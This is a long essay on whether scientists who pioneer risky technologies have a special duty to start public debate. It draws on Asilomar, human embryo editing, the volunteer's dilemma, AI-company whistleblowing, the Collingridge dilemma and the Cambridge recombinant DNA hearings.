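Scientists who set the terms of a debate often assume that the public objects to a technology because it lacks knowledge, and that information will remove the objection. Critics call this assumption the deficit model. Berg and Singer come close to it in their 1995 article. They blame "widespread scientific illiteracy" for the stricter rules on genetically modified plants, and are amused that leading American chefs reject food from these plants while accepting products of cruder breeding methods.

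The sociologist Brian Wynne did much to discredit the deficit model with a study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England. In 1986 rain brought down radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident, and the government banned farmers in the area from selling their sheep. Officials first said the ban would last three weeks. They expected the soil to bind the caesium, as clay does, but the soil on the hills was peaty and the caesium kept returning to the grass. Some farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

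Scientists also tested a soil treatment by penning sheep on fenced plots. The farmers told them that hill sheep do badly in pens, but the scientists went ahead and later abandoned the experiment. Wynne found that the farmers had good reasons to distrust the officials, who had sounded certain when they were wrong and had ignored people who knew more about sheep. Giving the farmers more information about caesium would not have addressed those reasons.

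Cumbria suited Wynne's argument unusually well because the farmers had expert knowledge of their own. But people are sometimes just mistaken. In European surveys in the late 1990s, only about a third of respondents knew that ordinary tomatoes contain genes. Jasanoff and colleagues go too far when they write that public opposition reflects "not technical misunderstanding but different ideas" about how to live with technology, since it can reflect both. Still, someone who is wrong about tomatoes may have a sensible objection to one company owning the seeds, and correcting the mistake doesn't answer that objection.

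On this view, a duty to inform the public is not enough. A scientist who explains her work clearly answers the questions she thinks people should have, but the public may have other questions.

In *See-through Science* (2004), a pamphlet for the British think tank Demos, James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis proposed moving public discussion of technologies "upstream", to the stage when researchers and funders are still choosing directions. People could then ask why anyone needs a technology, who will control it and who will benefit, as well as whether it is safe. The British government had held a national debate on genetically modified crops in 2003, years after companies had developed them, so the public could say little except yes or no to finished products. Wilsdon and Willis hoped to start the discussion earlier for nanotechnology, which was then at an early stage.

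### Editing human embryos

Scientists had a chance to do things differently with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place and makes it much easier to edit the genes of a human embryo. A child born from an edited embryo could pass the changes on to later generations. In the spring of 2015, a group that included Baltimore and Berg urged scientists not to attempt such editing in patients for the time being and called for forums in which experts would inform the public about the technique. Another group, writing in *Nature*, asked researchers to stop modifying human embryos even in the laboratory.

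Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2015) argue in *Human genetic engineering demands more than a moratorium* that experts' calls for a halt are no substitute for richer public debate. They worry about a familiar pattern in which biologists raise the alarm, pause their research, hold a meeting and then resume. In *Barriers to inclusive deliberation and democratic governance of genetic technologies*, Taylor and Dewsbury (2019) trace how precedents from Asilomar appear in discussions of CRISPR. They argue that official definitions of risk and assumptions about the public make it harder for people to take part.

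At first the scientists seemed to accept this argument. In December 2015 American, British and Chinese academies held an international summit in Washington. Its organisers said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that the use was appropriate. But in 2017 a committee of the American academies listed conditions under which it thought trials could go ahead, and broad consensus was no longer one of them.

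In November 2018, just before the second summit, in Hong Kong, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The summit's organisers condemned him, but said in the same statement that it was time to define a responsible route to clinical trials. In three years the scientific leadership had gone from asking whether anyone should do this to asking how, and the public had not made any decision in between. This is much stronger evidence for the critics' view than the history of crops.

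He Jiankui's experiment is weaker evidence for their view. Some of them blame a scientific culture in which researchers are celebrated for breakthroughs and left to interpret their own limits. That culture may have encouraged him, but he also broke rules that nearly all his colleagues accepted, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. A wide public debate might not have stopped him either.

In 2019 Berg and 17 other scientists and ethicists called for a temporary worldwide halt to births of children with inheritable gene edits, after which each country could decide for itself following public discussion. The scientific academies instead convened an international commission. *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing* (Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, 2019) called the commission "premature and problematic", because a single body chosen by scientific academies would set the agenda for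 the world. The organisers of the third summit on human genome editing, held in London in 2023, concluded that inheritable editing was unacceptable for the time being.

In May 2025 three international organisations for cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. Most of their members work on treatments that don't affect a patient's descendants, so a halt would disrupt little of their work and might protect their field from a scandal. They may be right to ask for it, but professionals again proposed the terms of the pause, including its length.

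### The fiftieth anniversary

In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos and the synthetic biologist Drew Endy brought about 300 people to Asilomar for a meeting meant to answer some of these criticisms. Cernea Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, reports that Campos began with three rival accounts of the 1975 meeting there: a model of ethical self-government, a needless disruption of research, and an elitist attempt to escape regulation. The organisers reserved places for young researchers and invited activists, artists and members of Indigenous groups.

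| | 1975 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 155, mostly biologists and journalists | About 300, including social scientists, activists and artists |
| Subject | Safety of recombinant DNA experiments | Five themes, from biological weapons to public involvement |
| Result | One statement, which participants voted on | 27 "entreaties", each with the support of at least 10% of participants |
| Commitment | To work under the containment rules | None |
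| Missing | Deliberate misuse, commercial use, most ethical questions | Human embryo editing, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, gene drives |

Gene drives are engineered genes that spread through a wild population and could, for example, wipe out a region's malaria-carrying mosquitoes. According to Cobb, who took part, the organisers didn't want any of these subjects left out. They had specifically suggested the experiments on viruses as a topic, and opponents of gene drives were present, but the participants talked about other things.

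Some people welcomed the wider guest list. ISAAA AfriCenter, which promotes biotechnology in Africa, noted that the continent had not been represented in 1975. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that he had come to believe researchers shouldn't be the only ones with a say. But the organisers still chose the guests. Kosmehl (2025), a campaigner against genetically modified seeds, attended as one of the young participants with the help of a grant. In *On Trust*, Kong (2025), another participant, described the gathering as "our own collective bubble".

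Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) makes a more serious criticism by comparing what participants promised or requested at the two meetings. In 1975, scientists promised to restrict their own experiments, and the NIH could turn that promise into rules. The 2025 participants issued requests, mostly to other people. These requests didn't require the signatories to do anything, so regulators had nothing to adopt. The essay argues that at both meetings the public was mainly an audience for scientists' accounts of their own responsibility.

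No meeting could easily satisfy this critic completely. The scientists in 1975 could make a promise that mattered because they were few and did the experiments themselves. A larger and more varied group represents more interests, but most of its members have no experiments to give up. The organisers might have done better to ask researchers what they would refrain from doing in the meantime and let everyone else work on the agenda.

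### Can a scientist start a debate without framing it?

When only specialists can see a danger, one of them has to describe it first, and any description leaves things out. Suppose a microbiologist tells a newspaper that her plastic-eating bacterium might destroy a city's wiring. The reporter will write about wiring, but people who live near a landfill site may care more about the smell, the lorries or who owns the bacterium. She can't raise concerns that haven't occurred to her, and critics can't reasonably expect her to warn people without framing the issue.

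The public can expect a scientist who starts a debate to settle no more of it than she has to. In their 1973 letter, Singer and Söll named a hazard and asked for a committee of "appropriate individuals", leaving others to decide who was appropriate and what to do. In its 1974 letter, Berg's committee went further and said who should attend the next meeting, what they should discuss and which agency should draw up guidelines. Only specialists could have listed the experiments to put off, but people who didn't understand plasmids could still have views about who should be invited.

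An early debate gives people more choice about the technology, but it also gives pioneers more power over how people picture it. In the early stages there are no products, accidents or independent experts, so the public depends almost entirely on the pioneers for its idea of what the technology might become. De Garis's audiences, for instance, could discuss artilects only as he described them. Hearing from scientists in rival fields and from people who have lived with similar technologies would help.

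Letting someone else set the agenda doesn't remove the problem either, because they will frame the debate in their own way too. Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025* reports that a 2025 conference held by the critics' own organisation, the Global Observatory for Genome Editing, dealt with human dignity, inequality between rich and poor countries, and the limits of focusing on technical risk. These subjects are important, but they are the ones the organisers had been writing about for years. A patient with an inherited disease might have started by asking how soon a treatment would be available.

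The critics are right that scientists have no special claim to choose the questions, though no one else has a perfect claim either. It helps to have several organisers with different interests and to let participants change the questions during the debate.

### What the critics would have a pioneer do

The critics don't want pioneers to keep quiet. Jasanoff and colleagues call it "wholly laudable" that leading scientists ask for responsible research. In 2019 they asked scientists to keep reflecting on their own practices with scholars from other disciplines and members of the public from varied political and religious backgrounds. Saha and colleagues proposed the Observatory as a place for such exchanges. They didn't want it to advise governments, which would have made it another expert committee.

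For the microbiologist, this would mean publishing what she has found, what she doesn't know and any patent she has applied for. She would then ask a body with no stake in the bacterium, perhaps a city council or a public library, to organise the discussion, and would attend as a witness. She wouldn't bring proposed safety rules, because people would then spend the evening discussing those.

She would also expect to return for further discussion. *CRISPR Democracy* recommends a method from a 1996 National Research Council report, in which experts and the public take turns. Residents might ask who would pay to replace damaged cables, and engineers would estimate the cost. Someone might then ask whether it would be cheaper to use less PVC, and the experts would study that question, which a microbiologist had no reason to consider. The Asilomar organisers already planned to revise their safety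 rules in this way, and the critics want the choice of questions to be revised in this way too.

Finally, she would have to accept that people might decide against the technology. Jasanoff and colleagues cite Germany's national Ethics Council, which considered in 2011 whether to allow genetic testing of embryos before implantation. Eleven members wanted to forbid it, and the 13 in the majority wanted to allow it only under tight restrictions, which parliament then adopted.

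All this is slow and requires more of a pioneer than Berg's approach did. She may have to answer questions for years in a debate she doesn't control, while other laboratories carry on. She can still make promises about her own work without waiting for anyone. Berg put his experiments aside after Pollack's warning, more than two years before the moratorium.

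## Whether pioneering a technology creates a special duty

A microbiologist who breeds a bacterium that eats PVC helps to create a danger. She also knows about it before most people, can get reporters to listen, hopes to profit from a patent, has a public grant and works as a scientist. Any of these could give her a special duty to start public debate. Pioneers often have all six, so looking at people who have only one or two helps to show which ones create the duty.

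### Having helped to cause the danger

Heather Douglas argues that scientists have the ordinary duties not to be reckless or negligent. These duties are hard to apply to a pioneer because it is hard to decide which risks are unreasonable and what the pioneer should have known.

Some large risks are reasonable. Douglas gives the example of a driver who speeds through a city to get a badly injured person to hospital, rather than for fun. To decide what someone should have known, people usually ask what a reasonable person would have thought of in the same position. Douglas thinks this is easier to judge for scientists than for most people, because they belong to close communities that discuss the implications of their work. One can look at what a scientist's colleagues were saying before a risky experiment about what would happen if it worked and what could go wrong.

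This test works less well for pioneers. A new field may contain a dozen people who all overlook the same risk. If none of them mentions the possibility of an escape, for example, each can claim to have been as careful as her colleagues. But Douglas says scientists may need to reflect more deeply than they are used to, so she probably wouldn't accept this excuse from a whole field.

Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?* describes it as reckless to recognise plausible unintended effects and do nothing about them. De Garis did warn people, but that alone doesn't clear him of recklessness, just as a driver who speeds for fun is still reckless if he sounds his horn. Helping to cause a danger mainly supports a duty to reduce it, by making the work safer or by stopping.

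Douglas notes that people disagree most about which risks are justified when those who bear the risk had no say in it. A scientist who wants to know whether a risk she creates is reasonable may therefore have to ask the people who would bear it, which can support a duty to start public debate.

A charity trustee who approved the microbiologist's grant after reading one page about landfill helped to make the bacterium possible but knows almost nothing about it, so he can't usefully inform anybody. He could have asked whether anyone had considered that it might escape, and he still can. Contributing without knowledge seems to create a duty to find out. That duty would also apply to Michael Korkin, who built the machine on which de Garis evolved his networks and arguably did as much for artificial brains as de Garis.

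### Knowing before others do

Researchers are often the first people, and sometimes the only ones, who can see what damage their work might do. Rippe and Willemsen (2018), in *The Idea of Precaution*, conclude that researchers must tell the authorities and the public early about developments that could plausibly, on scientific grounds, cause serious damage, even if nobody can say how likely it is. The burden of proof then falls on the people whose work causes the fear, who have to show that the damage is extremely improbable or scientifically absurd.

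Rippe and Willemsen leave most of the later steps to others. The state has to receive such reports and react quickly, and citizens have to decide which risks are worth taking, since that depends on values. Their argument therefore supports a duty to inform early.

Suppose a retired biochemist with no connection to the laboratory reads the microbiologist's paper and realises, as she has not, that the bacterium could survive in dry cable ducts. He contributed nothing to the danger, but he is the only person who knows about it, so he ought to tell her, and the regulator if she ignores him. His duty becomes much weaker once they know. Similarly, de Garis had less to tell people in 2001 than in 1989, because Hans Moravec, Kevin Warwick and Bill Joy had by then published their own warnings or forecasts.

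Knowing about a danger doesn't, by itself, support much more than a duty to inform people. If people misunderstand the biochemist's letter, he should probably write a clearer one, but knowing about cable ducts doesn't make him good at organising a public meeting.

### Being able to do something about it

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette bases scientists' special duties largely on what they can do. Scientists can find out things that other people can't and have access to the equipment to do it. Scientific American's *Scientists’ powers and ways they shouldn’t use them* summarises her 1994 book on research ethics and compares this view to Spider-Man's motto that great power brings great responsibility.

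Shrader-Frechette (2012), in *Taking action on developmental toxicity*, applies the argument to chemicals that harm children before or soon after birth and may cause disease decades later. Nearly everyone buys products that contain such chemicals, so she thinks every citizen should help to stop the harm. She thinks scientists and doctors should do more because, other things being equal, people who are more able to prevent harm have a greater responsibility to do so. Her example suits the argument well because only 7% of the chemicals that companies produced in large volumes had ever been assessed for effects on development or toxicity to children, and few people outside science could do the missing tests.

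She considers the objection that scientists should stay neutral, and answers that objectivity means absence of bias and that nobody expects a scientist to be neutral about whether the earth is flat. She also cites the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which says scientists have an "added responsibility" to speak out when public health or safety is at risk.

A toxicologist who is excellent at testing a chemical might be hopeless at getting people to talk about it. A television presenter with three million viewers could start a debate far more easily than a microbiologist could, so if the ability to be heard creates a duty, the presenter has a stronger one. In 1939 Szilard understood the danger of a chain reaction, but he needed Einstein, who hadn't worked on fission, to sign the letter to Roosevelt.

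Being able to get a hearing is therefore the most direct reason to start a debate, but one of the worst reasons for singling out pioneers. Pioneering can attract attention, and reporters came to de Garis partly because he built artificial brains. But a duty based on getting a hearing would be a general one that weighed more on famous people. *Free Riders and Pious Sons* states a general duty of this kind, to prevent serious harm when we reasonably can, given the burden on ourselves and the benefit to others.

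### Profit, public money and promises

Shrader-Frechette also thinks that people who benefit from a harm owe more than those who don't. She estimates that a wealthy person in a rich country, such as a doctor or scientist, might cause up to $225,000 of damage a year through fossil fuel pollution. She starts with an estimate of up to $9,000 for each person in the developed world and multiplies it by 25, because the richest tenth of people appear to cause about 25 times as much of this pollution as the poorest tenth. This is a mistake because the $9,000 is for an average person, not someone in the poorest tenth, so the true figure must be a lot lower.

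The moral point doesn't depend on the figure, but it is mostly a reason to pay rather than to start a debate. Someone who profits from pollution owes the victims compensation or a cleaner product. A pensioner who has never heard of the bacterium benefits from it if her fund holds shares in the company that will sell it, but it would be odd to say that she must start a debate about it. The microbiologist should disclose her patent, and perhaps spend some of the royalties on safety tests.

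Shrader-Frechette thinks scientists also owe the public something in return for government support. Governments pay for much of their education, fund their research and license some of their professions. This supports a duty to tell taxpayers what their money paid for. A medieval historian with a public grant has the same duty, but nobody expects her to start a public debate about hazards outside her field, such as landfill.

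A duty based on public funding would also exempt scientists funded by industry. Shrader-Frechette cites AAAS figures that industry pays for roughly 75% of American science, and a company's bacterium would be just as dangerous as a university's. Such a duty would be owed only to the public that paid for the research, even if the technology endangered others. De Garis worked in Japan, Belgium, the United States and China, but if artilects were dangerous, they would threaten people in countries that never funded him.

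The promises researchers make to get funding may matter more than its source. In *Dead Zone of Accountability*, Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) discuss machine-learning papers that claim benefits for society but support the claims only with scores on standard test data. Such claims attract money and influence, and they argue that researchers should have to state them openly and defend them. They respond to the objection that this isn't a researcher's job by saying there is a middle ground between doing all of this work and doing none of it.

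This argument concerns promised benefits that never arrive, but one can extend it to harms. A scientist who tells a funder that her bacterium will clean up landfill can hardly say she has no responsibility for its effect on wiring. If she made the promise in the newspapers, she has already started a one-sided public debate, and it seems fair to expect her to explain the risks as well.

### Holding the post of a scientist

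The duties a scientist has because of her role depend on what people think the role includes. Kou and colleagues say that people expect machine-learning researchers above all to build models that perform well. *Startup Ethics*, a study of scientists and engineers at the failed blood-testing company Theranos, takes a much broader view. It argues that everyone their work affects is their "patient", as a doctor's patients are, and that they should try to alert those at risk. Douglas (2021) says in *Scientific freedom and social responsibility* that recent statements of scientists' responsibilities include benefiting humanity and no longer treat social responsibility as opposed to scientific freedom.

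None of this amounts to a duty to start debate, and neither do the professional codes. Frida Kuhlau comes closer to proposing one. Uppsala University's *Scientists have a responsibility for research that can be used to harm* (2013) quotes her view that the scientific community should encourage discussion of dual-use research. She wants permanent arrangements for people with a stake in the research to discuss it and share responsibility. But she gives this task to the community, so an individual scientist could do their part just by joining discussions that others start.

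If de Garis's duty came with his post, it ended when he retired in 2010, although he still had his knowledge and his audience. A doctoral student on her first day has the role but almost none of the knowledge or audience. Employers and professional bodies can add duties to a role, but they also have to prepare people for them. Bezuidenhout and Morrison quote a 2007 statement by the American biosecurity board that people involved in any stage of life sciences research must avoid or minimise the harm from malicious use of the results. They also point out that scientists' training in ethics is uneven.

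### A brain builder in 2001

In "Taking Due Care" (2008), Kuhlau and three colleagues combined several of these considerations into five conditions for deciding when life scientists have a duty to prevent harm. They had bioterrorism in mind, so applying the conditions to artificial brains is a stretch, but one can ask whether somebody in de Garis's position in 2001 would have met them.

1. *The harm falls within the scientist's professional responsibility.* Thinking about what artificial brains could become was part of a brain builder's job. Preventing a world war over them was not, just as Kuhlau and her colleagues hold that preventing bioterrorism is beyond the responsibility of life scientists.
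2. *The scientist is able to prevent it.* One brain builder could not have prevented artilects, though he could publish a warning.
3. *The harm is reasonably foreseeable.* He could foresee that it was possible. Nobody in 2001 had good grounds for calling it probable, and de Garis was wrong about the methods and many of the dates.
4. *The harm is greater than the benefits.* Extinction would outweigh any number of cleaning robots, but the machine he had in 2001 could hurt nobody. The answer depends on whether one counts only that machine or everything that might follow from it.
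5. *Nobody else could prevent it more easily.* A government could have done far more than he could, but somebody had to tell it first.

On this test, he had no duty to prevent artilects, but he probably had a duty to consider the dangers and tell people about them. Kuhlau and colleagues accept similar duties for life scientists.

Whether a pioneer has a special duty depends mostly on how one reads the condition that the harm be foreseeable. Kuhlau and her colleagues conclude that scientists' responsibility includes preventing "foreseeable and highly probable harm". If it ends there, a scientist who sees a one-in-ten chance of human extinction has no duty to act, which can't be right. Rippe and Willemsen require only that serious damage be plausible. Their standard seems better for a step that takes little sacrifice, such as giving a warning, and Kuhlau's for one that takes a lot, such as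 giving up a career.

### Responsibility that everyone shares

None of these grounds applies only to pioneers. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought it was often a mistake to look for a few responsible people. Her main example was clothing made in sweatshops. A factory owner who locks the fire exits is to blame for that, but shoppers, retailers and governments also help keep such factories in business, mostly without breaking any rule.

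Young called the usual approach the liability model. People who follow it look for whoever caused a harm and, by doing so, tend to clear everyone else. In her own model, the social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to a process with unjust results shares a responsibility to change it, whether or not they are to blame. How much each person should do depends on their power over the process, privilege within it, interest in changing it and ability to act with others.

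Young was writing about injustice that already exists, so her account needs some stretching to cover a risky invention. AI is a reasonable fit, because investors, chip makers, customers and governments all keep the work going. Some survey evidence suggests that experts spread the responsibility too. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 who was responsible for addressing 24 risks. The experts gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, although they judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable. The study's definition of responsibility combined capability, obligation and causal influence, so the results can't show which of these the experts thought mattered. The questions were also about types of organisation, not individual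 scientists.

Young's account supports a duty to start debate better than most other accounts do, because she thought people could meet this kind of responsibility only by joining others in public, political action. But it covers almost everybody, and she didn't want to blame people for what they had failed to do. Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) that if nobody is ever to blame for having done nothing, people can put off their responsibility for ever. Impact Ethics raises a related worry about dual-use research, where responsibility is shared unevenly and can end up being taken by nobody.

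### Why everyone may stay silent

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann published a simple model of this problem, called the volunteer's dilemma. In it, n people know about a danger, and one warning is enough. Anyone who speaks loses c. If nobody speaks, each person loses b, which is more than c. Everyone therefore wants somebody to speak but would prefer it to be somebody else.

Suppose each person independently stays silent with probability q. Someone who speaks loses c for certain. Someone who stays silent loses b only if the other n − 1 people are silent too, so her expected loss is b × q^(n−1). People will leave the choice to chance only if both options cost them the same, since otherwise they would always take the cheaper one. This gives

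c = b × q^(n−1), so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

All n people are silent with probability q^n, which is

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If speaking costs a tenth of what each person would lose, the results are as follows.

| People who know | Chance that a given person speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 6% |
| 20 | 11% | 9% |
| 100 | 2% | 10% |

So the danger is about ten times as likely to go unreported with a hundred witnesses as with two. Each extra witness gives the others a better excuse to keep quiet, whereas in the unilateralist's curse, extra people make it more likely that somebody speaks by mistake.

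This only illustrates what might happen among scientists. Nobody has measured c and b for them, they don't all stand to lose the same amount, and de Garis's experience suggests that one warning is seldom enough. Experiments support only part of the model. When the economists Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith ran the game in a laboratory, individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, but the larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer.

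The game also has other solutions, in which one particular person always speaks and the rest stay silent. Nobody gains by departing from these, and the danger always gets reported. This may be the best argument for giving pioneers a special duty. The microbiologist might deserve the duty no more than the referee of her paper does, but assigning it to one person works better than assigning it to everyone, and she usually knows about the danger first. The rule is less useful when hundreds of people contributed and nobody can say who the pioneer is. The microbiologist may also have the strongest motive to keep quiet, so it would be sensible to make the referee responsible for speaking if she doesn't.

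### What it costs to speak

The rule should also assign the duty to someone who can speak without serious harm to herself. If speaking would harm a person more than it would benefit her (c > b), she has no selfish reason to speak even when she is the only one who knows. Junior scientists are often in this position, since they need references and new contracts. Tyler Shultz was a recent graduate when he raised concerns about Theranos's blood tests with his managers, a regulator and a journalist. His parents reportedly spent more than $400,000 on lawyers. A duty that imposes only reasonable burdens can't require everyone to take such risks, though it might still require a junior researcher to tell a senior one.

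Employers can make speaking out even harder with secrecy agreements. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and six signed anonymously. The letter argued that the companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems and had little obligation to share it. Without effective government oversight, it said, staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. It added that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks came from legal work.

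The signatories mostly relied on what they knew, and said little about having helped to build the systems. They asked companies to do four things:

- make no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not punish such criticism by withholding money that staff have earned;
- give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- support a culture of open criticism, while protecting trade secrets;
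- not retaliate against staff who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed.

One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, though he expected to lose shares that he estimated were about 85% of his family's wealth. In May 2024, after the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares.

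Legislators have since met some of these demands. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. But the law protects only reports to managers and officials, and only by staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who builds a dangerous system but has no such role may not qualify.

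From August 2026, an existing EU whistleblower directive was due to protect people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive also protects people who go public if official reports have failed or the danger is imminent, but only if they are reporting a breach of the law. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover employees and contractors who report dangers to public safety as well as violations of law, but as of October 2026 it appears not to have passed.

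These laws mainly protect people who warn someone able to act. Someone who wants to start a public debate about a lawful research programme, using what she learned at work, has very little protection. Pioneers who run laboratories or companies need it less, because nobody above them is likely to sack them for speaking, so they have a weaker excuse for silence than their staff. De Garis, for example, ran his own project for years while telling reporters that such work might exterminate humanity, and he mostly risked his reputation.

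## Whether early public debate changes what happens

A pioneer who is free to speak has little reason to start a debate if it won't change anything, and it is hard to find out whether it would. Rowe et al. (2005) tried to assess a British debate about genetically modified crops, and noted in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement* that researchers had rarely evaluated such exercises rigorously. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases, and in each one has to guess what would have happened without the debate.

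### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why such debates are hard to time. Early on, people can easily change a technology but can't tell what effects it will have. Later they know the effects, but changing the technology has become slow and expensive. He called this the "dilemma of control" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018).

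One of Collingridge's examples was a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Britain could easily have restricted cars then, but it would have done so for the wrong reason. By the time people were worrying about exhaust fumes, whole cities depended on driving. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that interest groups form around a technology and obstruct later attempts to control it.

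Suppose the microbiologist can warn people about her PVC-eating bacterium only once. Each year she understands the danger better, but more landfill companies rely on the product. The invented figures below illustrate her choice of when to warn them.

| When she warns | Chance she has identified the real danger | Chance people can still avoid it | Chance the warning works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
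| Year 5 | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Year 10 | 90% | 10% | 9% |

On these figures she should wait until year 5. But she can't know the figures in advance, and if the companies sign long contracts in year 4, she will have waited too long.

The dilemma is less severe in practice because the microbiologist can speak more than once. She can say in year 1 what she doesn't know, and return when she has learned more. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out to be wrong. If she follows that advice, she doesn't need an accurate forecast to say something useful. She could ask the company to try the bacterium at one sealed site before selling it to a hundred. Genus and Stirling, who reassessed Collingridge's work, describe him as wanting to shift control of technology away from incumbent interests and towards people who are usually excluded. That shift also requires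 somebody to tell those people early.

Early warnings will often be wrong, though. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, described the risk that tiny self-copying machines would consume the living world, a scenario known as "grey goo". By 2004 he wished he had never used the term. He had come to think that manufacturers would not need machines that could copy themselves in the wild, and that the term distracted people from more likely dangers.

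The harm done by a false alarm depends mostly on what it asks people to give up. If ten fields each pause one kind of experiment for a year, and nine of them were harmless, preventing a catastrophe in the tenth would easily justify the pauses. If all ten close for good, society loses nine harmless fields, which is much harder to justify. So pioneers should usually ask for less the earlier they speak.

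### Cambridge sets its own rules

In 1976 Harvard planned a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research. Scientists at the university disagreed about it publicly, and a local weekly newspaper ran an exposé. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* describes how the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, then held two open hearings, on June 23 and July 7, before overflowing audiences. At the second, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed either of the two highest levels of containment. It also voted to set up a review board.

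Some people urged the city manager to appoint a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained that he had rejected this because it would create antagonism. He instead chose residents with no experience of biological research. Cambridge Day mentions a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a physician and a scholar of urban development. It reports that there were seven members, but Dalton counts eight in *DNA, Eventually*.

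The board met twice a week for four months and listened to both sides. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, its members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. They agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. In February 1977 the council made almost all of their recommendations law, and Alfred Vellucci, the mayor who had attacked the research, voted in favour.

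The hearings delayed the riskier experiments by about seven months and added some rules, such as the requirement in Cambridge City Council (1977) that each institution write a manual of its procedures. The NIH could only threaten to withhold its own money, but GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) reports that the city held privately funded researchers to the same standards under the new law. This mattered because biotechnology companies were just starting up.

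People who wanted to keep the research out of Cambridge failed. GBH reports that scientists now credit the hearings with making the city a world centre for biotechnology. That may be partly true, since companies like to know the rules before they build. But Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT, so it would probably have attracted the industry anyway.

The board may simply have believed the better speakers. Cambridge Day says the scientists in favour had the more polished argument, but also that the existing data supported them. The later safety record suggests that the board reached a sensible decision, and lay people with four months to study the question could clearly follow the science.

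### A national debate about GM crops

In 2003 the British government had to decide whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially. It sponsored a public debate called "GM Nation?" and promised to take the findings into account, according to *The origins of the debate*, written by the debate's evaluators. An independent board ran the debate, while other groups reviewed the science and the economics.

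The public debate on GM crops began with six regional events, and The Open University gives estimates of 400 to 700 further meetings around the country. The organisers received about 37,000 feedback forms from participants, and more than half of the respondents never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain. Most participants had chosen to come, so the organisers also recruited small discussion groups of people who had shown no particular interest in the subject. These people were less hostile at first but became more worried as they learned more.

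The evaluators ran their own survey to check how well the debate represented the public. They found 36% opposed to GM food and crops, 13% in support and 39% undecided, according to press reports collected in GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*. Outright opposition was much less common than the forms suggested, but the survey supported some of the debate's other conclusions. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) says 85% thought too little was known about long-term health effects to make a decision, and 79% wanted organisations separate from government to regulate GM food.

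In March 2004 the government approved one type of GM maize in principle, with conditions, and opposed growing the GM beet and oilseed rape that it had tested. It based these decisions mainly on field trials that compared how the crops affected wildlife. The company that owned the maize withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. So Britain ended up without commercial GM crops, as the people who filled in forms had wanted, but the government could easily have made the same decision without asking them.

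Michael Meacher, who was environment minister until June 2003, told the Open University that the public debate on GM crops was "cheese-paring" because the government didn't want many people to take part. He was a critic of GM crops and had just lost his job, so he may have been unfair. The organisers did get the budget doubled and the timetable extended. A bigger budget would have brought in more people, but ministers would still have had the field trials to consider, and no clear rule for what to do when the public disagreed with the results.

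### Debates with nobody to act on them

GM Nation? came late, and the organisers of the US National Citizens' Technology Forum wanted to ask people earlier. In March 2008, according to Foresight Institute's *US citizens weigh in on nanotechnology for human enhancement*, they brought together 86 people in six panels around the country to discuss using nanotechnology and related fields to improve human abilities. The participants, who had no expertise in the subject, read background material, met face to face and questioned scientists in nine two-hour online sessions. Each panel then wrote a report.

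North Carolina State University's *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns* reports that the participants became more worried as they learned more. This is further evidence against the deficit model, since the organisers gave people plenty of information and it didn't remove their objections.

The forum doesn't seem to have changed any decision. Its recruiters told people they would produce recommendations for policymakers, but *The U.S. National Citizens’ Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* points out that the panels' reports had no formal or direct link to policy decisions. The panels could still have influenced policy indirectly, for example if an official read a report. But nobody had asked for their advice, and most of the technologies didn't exist, so it isn't clear what an official would have done with it.

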